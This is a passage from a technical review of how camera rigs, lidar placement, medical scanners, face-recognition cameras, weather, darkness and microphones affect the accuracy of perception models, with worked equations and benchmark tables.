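relative loss = (score on own rig − score on new rig) / score on own rig

When the field of view changed, BEVFusion, BEVDet and PETR lost nearly all their accuracy. PETR and Fast-BEV had similar losses on the fire engine and lorry rigs. However, BEVFusion and BEVDet lost less accuracy on new rigs after training on some of the more complex rigs.

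Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on scenes from six rigs, keeping the total amount of data the same as for a single rig. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than detectors trained on those rigs. This was better than the average result of training on a single rig, but no better than the result from the best single rig.

All these detectors were weak even on their own rigs, where the best averaged a score of 0.163 out of 1. Stronger detectors might lose a different share of their accuracy, and real cameras would also differ in lens and image processing, which the simulation left out.

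### Rig Contrastive Distance

Bader and colleagues also wanted to predict which rigs would be hard for a detector before anyone drove with them. Their measure, Rig Contrastive Distance, needs only the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. For every pair of cameras from the two rigs, it computes a cost:

cost = λₜ × distance between positions + λᵣ × angle between directions + λ_f × difference in field of view

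An algorithm then pairs up the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible. If one rig has more cameras, some stay unpaired, and the measure adds a penalty equal to the difference in number divided by the larger number. For rigs with eight and six cameras, that is 2/8 = 0.25. The result is

Rig Contrastive Distance = α × average cost of the pairs + (1 − α) × penalty

Bader and colleagues chose the weights so that the distance, multiplied by a constant K, matched the losses between the basic rig and its variants as closely as possible. For BEVDet they obtained λₜ = 2.427, λᵣ = 0.346, λ_f = 0.227, α = 0.679 and K = 0.232.

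If the cameras' field of view changes from 65° to 90° while their positions, directions and number stay the same, the average cost is 0.227 × 25 ≈ 5.7, with fields of view measured in degrees. The distance is then 0.679 × 5.7 ≈ 3.9. Multiplying this distance by K gives a predicted loss of about 89%, which fits the near-total loss in the experiment. Moving every camera by half a metre would give a predicted loss of about 19%, with positions measured in metres.

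The measure is meant mainly to rank rigs by difficulty. Bader and colleagues checked the ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for rigs that were not used to choose the weights.

| Detector | Average score on its own rig | Rank correlation, weights fitted per detector | Same, without field of view | Rank correlation, one set of weights for all |
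|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.163 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| BEVDet | 0.155 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| PETR | 0.149 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

For BEVFusion and BEVDet, the ranking became much worse without the field of view and hardly changed without the camera position. Only PETR depended mainly on position, without which the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.22. Bader and colleagues conclude from the large λₜ that position matters most and field of view matters less, but the weights can't be compared directly because λₜ multiplies metres and λ_f multiplies degrees.

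The poor result for Fast-BEV may come from the fitting. Its three λ weights and K are all exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting never changed them from their starting values. The field of view would then outweigh everything else because it is measured in degrees, and leaving it out did raise the correlation to 0.68.

A car maker could use the distance to decide which new model needs test drives first. It is less suitable for predicting the size of the loss, which Bader and colleagues call unstable.

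The type of detector also matters. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, found that the most robust designs build a dense overhead map by backward projection. These detectors start from a place on the map and use the camera's calibration to find the pixels that show it. However, Kuang (2026), in *CoIn3D*, still reports that multi-camera detectors perform poorly on camera configurations missing from their training.

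### Laser scanners on cars, drones and walking robots

Lidar measures distances directly with a laser, so it doesn't have to infer them from an object's size. Moving the scanner still changes which surfaces its beams reach and how many points fall on each object. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition with 143 registered teams. Two of the competition's five tracks tested lidar detectors under such changes.

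Entrants in the sensor placement track had to build a detector that works with lidar positions missing from its training data. The organisers' detector reached a mean average precision of 0.605 and the winner's reached 0.784. That is a gain of 18 percentage points, or about 30%, though the report calls it an 18% relative improvement. The leaderboard shows how much a better method can help at unfamiliar positions, but it has no scores for familiar ones, so it doesn't show how much moving the lidar reduces accuracy.

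The winner also estimated the speed of objects poorly, with an average error of 2.57 metres per second, compared with 0.58 for the runner-up. On a combined score that includes such errors, the runner-up led 0.688 to 0.657. The runner-up may therefore be the better detector for a car that has to predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds.

In the cross-platform track, teams had labelled recordings from cars but only unlabelled ones from drones and four-legged robots. A walking robot carries its scanner lower than a car does and moves differently, so it records cars and people from unfamiliar angles. The winner averaged 58.5% for cars and pedestrians on the robot's recordings. The gain over the organisers' method is uncertain, because the report lists that method's car score as both 52.65% and 28.53%. The winner found many of the cars but often placed their boxes imprecisely, so its car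 score fell from 64% to 25% when a detected car had to overlap the true box by 70% instead of 50%.

### Pathology slides

To examine tissue for cancer, a laboratory cuts it into thin slices and stains them, usually with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The dyes absorb part of the light that passes through the slice:

transmitted light = incoming light × 10^(−A)

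where the absorbance A is proportional to the amount of dye in the light's path. Suppose a nucleus lets through 50% of the red light and the pale tissue around it 90%. With twice as much dye, the nucleus lets through 25% and the surroundings 81%. A thicker slice or a longer time in the dye therefore darkens nuclei much more than pale tissue, and making the whole picture brighter can't undo the change.

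A slide scanner is a microscope with a camera, and its lamp, lens, sensor and image processing also affect the image. Resolution differs between scanners, so a nucleus 8 micrometres wide spans 32 pixels at 0.25 micrometres per pixel but 16 at 0.5.

An older benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS, measures the combined effect of such differences. Models learn to detect tumours in lymph node slides from some hospitals and are then tested on slides from another.

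Many developers now use foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from many slides. Developers then train a small classifier on top for a specific diagnosis. The broad training was meant to make the models less dependent on the scanner. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on tissue imaged with more than one scanner and found that their output still varied with the scanner.

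*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites two further tests. PathoROB, a comparison of 20 foundation models with data from 34 medical centres, found that differences between centres unrelated to biology still affected the models. In the other test, researchers digitised identical slides on different devices, which isolates the effect of the scanner, unlike the earlier comparison between sites. The ranking of the images, measured by the AUC, stayed largely stable, but the scores shifted. Neither a larger model nor more training data reliably prevented the shift.

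A shift in scores can cause wrong diagnoses even when the classifier ranks every tumour above all healthy tissue. Suppose it gives healthy tissue scores of up to 0.4 and tumours at least 0.6, and the laboratory sets the threshold at 0.5. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.2, the AUC is still 1, but some healthy slides now score above 0.5 and the software flags them as tumours. Buyers of such software should ask for the AUC and for the error rates on each scanner at the threshold actually used.

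Developers can also correct the shift after the model has processed a slide. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses regions within a slide to correct the scanner's effect on the model's features without retraining the model.

### MRI scanners

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures radio signals from hydrogen atoms in a strong magnetic field. The pixel values usually have no fixed unit, so the same tissue may have a value of 300 on one vendor's scanner and 900 on another's. Rescaling the image can correct this, but changing the field strength also alters the contrast between tissues.

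Most hospital scanners have a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. In a common type of scan, the brightness of a tissue is roughly proportional to

1 − e^(−TR / T1)

where TR is the time between two radio pulses and T1 is a recovery time that depends on the tissue and grows with the field strength. Suppose T1 rises from 900 to 1,100 milliseconds in the brain's white matter and from 1,100 to 1,800 in its grey matter. With a TR of 600 milliseconds, white matter is 16% brighter than grey matter at 1.5 tesla and 48% brighter at 3 tesla. A program that learned at one field strength where the border between them lies may draw it in the wrong place at the other. Hospitals can adjust TR to the field strength, but their choices then add another difference between sites.

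The M&Ms challenge of 2020 was a public test of how well programs could outline the chambers of the heart in scans from several vendors' machines, including vendors for which the training set had no outlines.

### Mammography

A shift in scores can greatly change how many women an AI program recalls after breast screening. A screening service in north-east Scotland X-rayed 55,916 women between 2016 and 2019 and recalled 5.0% of them for further tests. A commercial AI program would have recalled 47.7% at the threshold its maker had set in advance. It ranked the mammograms well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its maker had not previously evaluated it on this model of mammography machine.

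The maker then calculated a new threshold for the site, but the program's recall rate also differed between versions of the machines' software. The program recalled 8% to 13% of women a month while the machines ran version 1.7, but 24% to 39% after an upgrade to version 1.8. The service had upgraded four machines on different dates, and each machine's recall rate jumped after its own upgrade. The AI program hadn't changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in a similar range, so the upgrade is a much more likely cause than a change in the women who came for screening.

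Separate thresholds for the two versions gave a recall rate of 13.0% among the 45,444 women whose images were not used to set them, compared with the 48.3% that the original threshold would have given. However, the program now flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening instead of 298. The first human reader had flagged 261, with a recall rate of 5.4%.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system performed similarly on machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE. Among Hologic machines, however, it recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer model and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older one, a gap that a comparison by brand alone would have missed. These were different women, so the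 machine may not explain the whole difference.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds with data from 2016, but the trial took place in 2023. In the first weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. After Kelly and colleagues adjusted the thresholds, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer machines may have contributed to the shift, as may changes in who came for screening, which varied considerably from week to week.

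To find such effects, developers need to know which software produced each image, and there can be many versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes about 40,000 mammography studies and lists at least four software versions for one Hologic model. It recommends considering both the version and the processing settings when assembling a training set.

### Cameras and skin tone in face recognition

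A face recognition system takes a photograph, finds the face in it and scores how similar that face is to one in a stored photograph. The camera can affect each step, and its effect can vary with skin tone. Darker skin reflects less light, so at the same exposure its image has a lower signal-to-noise ratio. Yevgeniy Sirotin of the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that tests such systems for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told ID Tech Wire that this is a physics problem.

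Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, examined 11 commercial camera systems from a 2018 DHS test. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) report that the study used the same matching program for all 11, so the program can't explain the differences between cameras. According to their summary, scores for two photographs of the same person were higher for lighter faces, and the strength of this effect depended on the camera system.

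Sirotin and Vemury also analysed 148 combinations of cameras and matching programs from 2019 and 2020 to find which personal characteristics best predicted the score for each. Lightness of the face was among the best predictors for 61% of the combinations, and race for 6%. In a later set of 158 combinations, Sirotin (2022) found an effect of skin tone in 85, among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white.

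Some cameras handle the full range of skin tones much better than others. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that nine of 40 combinations in the 2022 DHS test identified at least 95% of people of every skin tone. The news site MeriTalk reports that about 26 did so for medium skin tones, and that some systems had trouble exposing photographs of people with darker skin and, less often, very light skin.

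Poor lighting can also cause false matches between different people. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found more false matches when both faces in a pair appeared very dark or very bright in the photographs. It suggests aiming for a skin brightness between 160 and 205 on a scale of 0 to 255. In photographs from a real system with controlled conditions, 62% of the images of white men and 59% of those of white women were in that range, compared with 24% for African-American men and 28% for African-American women. Operators could narrow this gap by adjusting the lighting for each person.

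Official tests on stored photographs also show that the camera affects performance. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report by the US standards institute NIST (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019; summary reprinted in Explore AI Ethics, 2019), found different demographic patterns in errors for police photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. In the border pictures, systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was born in Africa or the Caribbean. The report attributes the difference to image quality, because the police photographs were taken with a standardised set-up designed to work for all races.

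More recent results for systems in regular use are better. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports success rates above 99% across demographic groups for identity checks at US airport security. However, MeriTalk reports that a prototype successfully captured faces 88% to 97% of the time, with lower rates for people with darker skin.

In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) traced one such failure to an open-source face detector. At the Maryland Test Facility, 624 volunteers used two photo kiosks intended for travel checks. The first kiosk failed to get a usable photograph of 2 people, and the second failed for 44 (7.05%). After accounting for age, glasses and head coverings, they estimated that the second kiosk would fail for 0.45% of people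 with the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% of those with the darkest.

The second kiosk used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. Cook and colleagues ran it on the first kiosk's photographs, and it missed 8.36% of the faces. A newer neural network missed none, so the photographs contained enough information to find them. On controlled portraits of the same volunteers, taken against a grey background without glasses or hats, the old detector missed only 0.32%, so a developer who tested it on such portraits would have had little reason to replace it.

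## Fog, rain, snow, glare and night driving

Fog, rain and nightfall change the light that reaches a car's camera. Some of these changes affect the whole image evenly, while others depend on an object's distance or on which lamp lights it.

### Fog

A standard equation describes how fog removes part of the light from an object and adds stray light in its place:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

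Here I is the value that the camera records at a pixel, J is the value it would record without fog, and A is the value it would record for fog so thick that nothing shows through. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d to the object in metres and on β, which measures how much light the fog removes per metre.

Two surfaces at the same distance receive the same added light, A · (1 − t), so the difference between them shrinks to the share t. Suppose the visibility is 100 metres, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Then

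exp(−100 · β) = 0.05, so β = ln(20) / 100 ≈ 0.030 per metre

At 50 metres, t = exp(−0.030 × 50) ≈ 0.22, so about 22% of the contrast remains. If a coat has a value of 40, the wall behind it 80 and the fog 200, the camera records about 164 for the coat and 173 for the wall, reducing the difference between them from 40 to about 9.

The added light also adds shot noise. If each unit of pixel value stands for 10 electrons, the coat and wall differ by 400 electrons in clear air, about 14 times the noise of a wall pixel. In the fog they differ by about 90 electrons, only twice the now higher noise. Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the noise.

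Researchers use the same equation to add fog to clear photographs. Foggy Cityscapes adds it to the daytime street scenes of Cityscapes, with β set to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. By the 5% definition, these values correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) lists results for models that label every pixel. The mean intersection over union of DDRNet, a small and fast network, falls from 77.8% in clear air to 66.1%, 62.2% and 56.1% as the fog thickens. Mask2Former, a much larger network, falls from 83.5% to 70.8% in the densest fog. Networks that Leta and colleagues trained on matched clear and foggy images lost less than 3 points, so most of the loss came from the fog's unfamiliar appearance. Real fog probably destroys more information, because the equation reduces a photograph's noise along with its contrast and leaves out the noise that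 real stray light would add.

### Rain and wet roads

A raindrop 2 millimetres wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second, or 6.5 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drop 2 metres away leaves a streak 32 pixels long and 1 pixel wide. At 20 metres, the streak is 3 pixels long and a tenth of a pixel wide. Nearby drops therefore appear as separate lines, while distant ones merge into a haze that lowers contrast much as fog does.

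*The Impact of Rain on Image Quality from Sensors* measured how much image quality falls in controlled rain. At 38 millimetres of rain an hour, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 45% at a distance of 40 metres. Weber contrast, which is the difference in brightness between an object and its background divided by the brightness of the background, fell by up to 70% at 30 metres. Fog would cause the same loss of contrast at a visibility of about 75 metres. Colour errors rose by 42%.

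Raindrops on the windscreen degrade the image more than drops in the air. Each one acts as a small lens that bends light from elsewhere in the scene into the camera, and it is too close to be in focus. A drop 3 millimetres wide and 6 centimetres from the camera covers about 50 pixels, enough to hide a pedestrian 50 metres away, who appears 34 pixels tall. The streak from a falling drop is gone in the next frame, but a drop on the windscreen stays until the wiper or the wind removes it.

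Water also changes how the road reflects light. A dry surface is rough and scatters light in all directions, including back to the car. A film of water fills the gaps and makes the surface more like a mirror, so most of the headlamps' light reflects forward, away from the car. The road then looks darker and its painted lines fade, while the lamps of oncoming cars reflect off the road as long streaks. By day, reflections of a bright sky can also hide the lines.

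### Snow, low sun and dirt

Falling snow blocks parts of the view with flakes that are larger and brighter than raindrops. Snow on the ground turns the road, kerb and pavement white, removing the cues that separate them. Automatic exposure that aims for medium brightness will also darken a mostly white scene, and the image may then lose detail on a person in dark clothes.

A low sun saturates the pixels around it and causes flare across the rest of the picture. If the flare adds 100 to every pixel, a coat at 40 against a wall at 80 becomes 140 against 180, and the Weber contrast falls from 50% to 22%. Fog can reduce contrast by a similar amount, but its effect grows with distance, whereas flare affects a pedestrian 5 metres away as much as one at 50.

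Dirt and wear build up on sensors over months. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) simulated several kinds of damage at three levels of severity and drove with the affected sensors. Sandblasted covers, which simulated heavy scratching and pitting, weakened the response of cameras and laser scanners. Silicone sealant, which simulated tree sap, had a milder effect. In a few cases the measurements became less uncertain, probably because the damage filtered out weak signals and left only the clearest features of the target car. On complete cars, the effects ranged from none to the assistance feature shutting down.

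### Roads lit by headlamps

Unlike daylight, headlamp light weakens with distance, so a person at 60 metres receives a quarter of the light that reaches a person at 30 metres. If a pixel imaging a coat collects 100 electrons at 30 metres, it collects 25 at 60, and its signal-to-noise ratio drops from 9.6 to 4.3 with the read noise of 3 electrons used earlier. The distant person also covers fewer pixels. Dipped headlamps point downwards, so they may light a person's shoes but leave the head and chest dark.

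*CoPT* (2025) notes that fog tends to change the look of a type of object uniformly, whereas lamps at night light some parts of an object and obscure others. A model that has learned to allow for fog has no such simple rule for a person at night when only their legs are lit.

Digitally darkened photographs don't reproduce most of the difficulties of night driving. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) darkened 100 images in small steps and recorded when each of four detectors first failed. The detectors' average failure points ranged from 88.5% to 98.8% of the maximum darkening. Pettersen and Zhu take this as a sign that the detectors can work at night, although they acknowledge that the images leave out headlamps. A darkened daytime photograph also keeps its even lighting and most of its low noise, and detectors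 do much worse in tests on real night images.

### Reliable distance in rain and darkness

Driver-assistance systems need an estimate of how far ahead their detectors are reliable. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test site where towers 10 metres apart produce artificial rain along more than 200 metres of track. The paper appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

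One dataset contains 1,231 labelled images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, taken with a car-mounted camera from 4 to 250 metres away. The images cover clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under LED street lamps. The dummy wore a plastic poncho against the rain. The poncho produced a halo that made the dummy easier to see, so the dummy wore it in dry weather too.

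The study's supplement gives nominal rainfall rates of 20 and 40 millimetres an hour, labelled heavy and excessive, but the main text gives 64. The lower figures are more likely to be correct, because the main text's source for the rainfall, Cowan and Stowe's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, reports measured averages of 21 and 40. The published scores combine the results for all rainfall rates in each lighting condition.

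For each image, Jiang and colleagues took the model's most confident detection of the target and calculated

y = intersection over union × confidence

where the first factor measures how well the predicted outline fits the true one. They then estimated how the mean and the spread of y change with the distance x, assuming that y follows a normal distribution at each distance. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the farthest point at which y is likely enough to exceed a chosen quality:

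PCD = max { x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres }

If y has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 at 60 metres, the probability that it exceeds 0.5 is about 75%. A distance of 60 metres then qualifies at y_thres = 0.5 if the developer requires a probability of 70%, but not 80%. To compare models, Jiang and colleagues averaged the PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds. The table shows these averages in metres, from the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance*. The first five models draw boxes around objects, and the other five mark their exact outlines.

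| Model | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Dummy, clear day | Dummy, rainy day | Dummy, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 10 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 35 | 24 |
| Mask R-CNN | 90 | 67 | 19 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
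| ConvNeXt-V2 | 89 | 79 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 0 |
| SOLOv2 | 37 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Mask2Former | 107 | 107 | 22 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| RTMDet | 43 | 35 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Averaged over the ten models, the distance for the car was 77 metres on a clear day, 62 metres in daytime rain and 21 metres in rain at night. Darkness therefore reduced the distance far more than rain did. The test didn't include a dry night, so it is unknown how much of the loss at night would remain without rain.

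The ranking of the models changed with the conditions. For the car, Deformable DETR had the longest distance of the five box detectors on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP went from last to first. On the rainy night, GLIP's distance was 37 metres and DyHead's was 22, although DyHead had the higher average precision, because GLIP's scores varied less and dropped less at long range. A developer who chooses a detector by its clear-weather score, or by average precision alone, could therefore choose the wrong one.

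Street lamps increased the distance for the car in nine of ten models, but all five box detectors did worse on the dummy under them. Light from above may have reduced the contrast between the dummy and the shiny road. The zeros in the last column may come from a fault in the dummy's outlines or in the scoring, because all five outline models scored zero even on the closest images, where some box detectors placed their boxes well.

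These averages include very strict thresholds and are shorter than the distance at which a car might first react. They also come from general-purpose models that were not trained on the test site. In Cowan and Stowe's tests, two ordinary cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range at 40 millimetres of rain an hour, but a camera with its own driver-assistance software lost only 20% of its range for detecting the car. Cowan and Stowe suggest the specialised software may explain the difference.

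### Fog, night, rain and snow in ACDC

Artificial rain on a closed track allows control but offers little variety. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) instead uses real images from Swiss roads, with 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow and 1,006 at night. Annotators assigned the pixels to 19 classes such as road, person and sky, which took 3.3 hours per image. To label areas that were too dark or blurred to recognise, they consulted the source video and a photograph of the same place on a clear day.

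Models trained only on Cityscapes did poorly in every condition and worst at night. HRNet, a leading network at the time, had a mean intersection over union of 80.4% on Cityscapes but 20.6% on the night images. After training on ACDC, it reached 65.3% at night and 75.0% overall.

Newer models start with much better performance. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained REIN on Cityscapes and ACDC's clear-weather images and compared it with a version trained on all weather conditions. Leta and colleagues matched the performance of HRNet with a network about 40% smaller.

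| Source | Model | Bad-weather and night images in training | Scored on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaridis and colleagues | HRNet | no | test set | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| Sakaridis and colleagues | HRNet | yes | test set | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* | REIN | no | validation set | 83.5% | 57.8% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
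| *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* | REIN | yes | validation set | 85.5% | 62.1% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Leta and colleagues | LiDSeg | yes | test set | 74.0% | 64.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% |

The validation set has about 100 images per condition and the test set 500, all from different places, so only scores on the same set are comparable. Night is the hardest condition in every row. A review, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), reports the same pattern for SegFormer, another network trained on Cityscapes, which scored 69.2% in fog and 40.3% at night.

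Larger models score higher overall on the test set than those in the table. Leta and colleagues list 78.4% for ViT-Adapter but give no separate figures for each condition, so it is unclear whether night scores have improved too. Models that learn from ACDC images without labels have improved most clearly. The best of eight such methods in 2021 reached 45.7%, and *Ultra* (2026) reports 73.0%.

One reason for the low night scores is that the images contain less information. Sakaridis and colleagues also used a score that gives credit for marking as unreadable any areas that annotators could not recognise from the image alone. Supplying the correct markings raised the score of a network called DeepLabv3+ by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 each in rain and snow.

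Lack of suitable training also explains part of the drop in performance. A version of DeepLabv3+ trained only on fog images scored 40.7% at night, while one trained only on night images scored 59.2%. The night-trained version also scored 58.5% in fog, higher than the fog-trained version's score at night.

The average over 19 classes can hide the errors that matter most to a driver. In snow, DeepLabv3+ had its lowest scores for road and pavement, which look alike when covered. It recognised people worst in fog, at 53.5%, compared with 67.4% at night. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to low contrast combined with the small size of distant figures. Models by Leta and colleagues had the opposite result on the validation images, scoring about 67% for people in fog and about 40% at night. The two studies used different networks and scenes, so neither settles whether fog or night is worse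 for detecting people.

### What a weather label combines

A model's score for "rain" or "fog" reflects everything that was different when those images were recorded, not just the weather. For example, the REIN model without bad-weather training scored 83.5% in fog but 78.6% on clear images. Since fog doesn't make streets easier to see, the foggy images must have differed in some other way, such as having simpler scenes or fewer of the objects that the model tends to confuse.

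Differences in traffic alone can make a detector score higher in rain than in clear weather, even when rain makes pedestrians harder to detect. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians within 30 metres and 50% of those farther away. If half the pedestrians in the clear-weather images are within 30 metres, it finds 70% overall. Suppose rain lowers both rates by 5 percentage points, but 80% of the pedestrians in the rainy images are within 30 metres because the car was moving through a crowded town centre. The detector then finds 77% overall.

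The Virginia test has a similar problem. The dummy was on average 153 metres away in the daytime rain images and 108 metres away in the clear ones. The greater distance lowers average precision in rain, regardless of how the rain itself affects the images. The PCD is less sensitive to this because it estimates performance at each distance.

Road surface and visibility can also vary separately. "Rain" can mean a downpour or a wet road under a clearing sky, and "snow" in ACDC covers both falling snow and snow-covered ground. The camera's position can also change with the conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted their camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather, so the windscreen affected only the fog, rain and snow images.

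Developers can separate these causes by recording visibility in metres, rainfall per hour, the light falling on the pedestrian, the state of the road and the distance to each object. Xia et al. (2025) labelled the recordings in *RainSense* by rain intensity and found that camera images blur in heavy and torrential rain. If they had used a single "rain" label, their results would have averaged those images with recordings made in drizzle.

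### Cars on sale

A finished car may do better than its detector because it can combine several sensors and many frames, or worse because it has to brake in time. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four popular crossover models in simulated rain for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). According to Automotive Fleet's *Lane Keeping Assistance Fails 69% of Time When Tested in Simulated Rainfall*, the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 33% of automatic emergency braking runs at 35 miles per hour (56 kilometres per hour) and left their lane in 69% of runs with lane keeping assistance. The cars are now at least five years old, and the braking target was a vehicle, which is much larger than a pedestrian.

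The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system hit fewer pedestrians overall, but IIHS found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. This fits the low scores of detectors in the dark, although crash records don't show whether the camera missed the person or the car was going too fast to stop. Both causes may contribute, since unlit roads often have higher speed limits.

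In 2025 IIHS published night-time track tests of three cars, using a dummy dressed in different clothes. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing did not help two of the cars, which hit the dummy wearing them in most runs. The third car nearly always stopped in time. The strips reflect headlamp light straight back to the car, so the camera may record a few very bright bands and little of the body between them. A detector that has learned the shape of a person may not recognise that pattern, even though a human driver would notice the strips from far away.

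## Microphones, rooms and background noise

A microphone measures small changes in air pressure thousands of times a second, and a speech recogniser turns these measurements into text. The recording depends on the speaker, the room, the device and every other sound nearby. A short equation combines them:

y = h * x + n

Here x is the speech as it leaves the speaker's mouth, y is the recording and n is the noise. The filter h describes how the room and the microphone change the speech. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the speech. For example, if a wall returns an echo at half strength after 50 milliseconds, then y(t) = x(t) + 0.5 · x(t − 0.05) + n(t), with t in seconds. A real room returns thousands of echoes, which merge into reverberation.

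Engineers express the balance between speech and noise in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Speech with ten times the power of the noise has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Speech with the same power as the noise has a ratio of 0 dB, and speech with a quarter of the power has a ratio of −6 dB. The pixel ratios in earlier sections compare amplitudes instead of powers, so a pixel ratio of 100 corresponds to 40 dB.

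The reverberation time, RT60, is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB after its source stops. In a room with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, a vowel still has a tenth of its power 0.1 seconds after it ends, when a much quieter consonant may already have begun.

### Distance, clipping, telephones and wind

When speech travels directly to a microphone, its power falls with the square of the distance. Moving the microphone from 0.5 to 4 metres away cuts that power to 1/64, a loss of 18 dB. Background noise and late echoes stay about equally strong throughout the room, so the ratio of direct speech to noise and echoes can drop from 20 dB to 2 dB.

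Audio can clip, just as pixels can. When speech is too loud for the electronics, they flatten the peaks of the wave, which adds frequencies that were not in the speech. Wind pushing on the microphone causes a strong low rumble that can make the recording clip even when the speaker is quiet.

A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 measurements of the sound a second, too few to represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy above that limit, so "sail" and "fail" become harder to tell apart. The codec, the program that compresses the call, also distorts the remaining frequencies.

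*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these changes to real speech and tested seven widely used recognisers. The table shows the recognisers' average word error rate in English.

| Change to the recording | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Reverberation, RT60 of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Microphone 4 to 16 metres away | 15.8% | 26.0% |
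| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile phone codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Short gaps filled with noise | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |

Tay and colleagues inserted three or five noise gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds between stretches of speech. The gaps had the largest effect on conversation. In Japanese conversation, the character error rate reached 138.7%, and a rate above 100% is possible only if the output contains text that wasn't in the speech. The gaps covered none of the words, so better training could in principle prevent these errors. The averages may also hide large differences between systems, because one system that outputs long passages nobody spoke can raise the mean for all seven.

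### Comparison with images

A microphone that weakens high frequencies resembles a camera that weakens blue. Both multiply parts of the signal by fixed factors, and software can restore the balance by dividing by the same factors, as long as the weakened part still stands out from the noise. Reverberation resembles motion blur because both spread each part of the signal over its neighbours.

The comparison fails when there are several sources. When a van is in front of a pedestrian, the pixels that show the van contain no light from the pedestrian. But sounds add together, so when two people talk at once, each microphone measurement is the sum of both voices. The voices differ in pitch and pause at different moments, so a person or a model can often still follow one of them.

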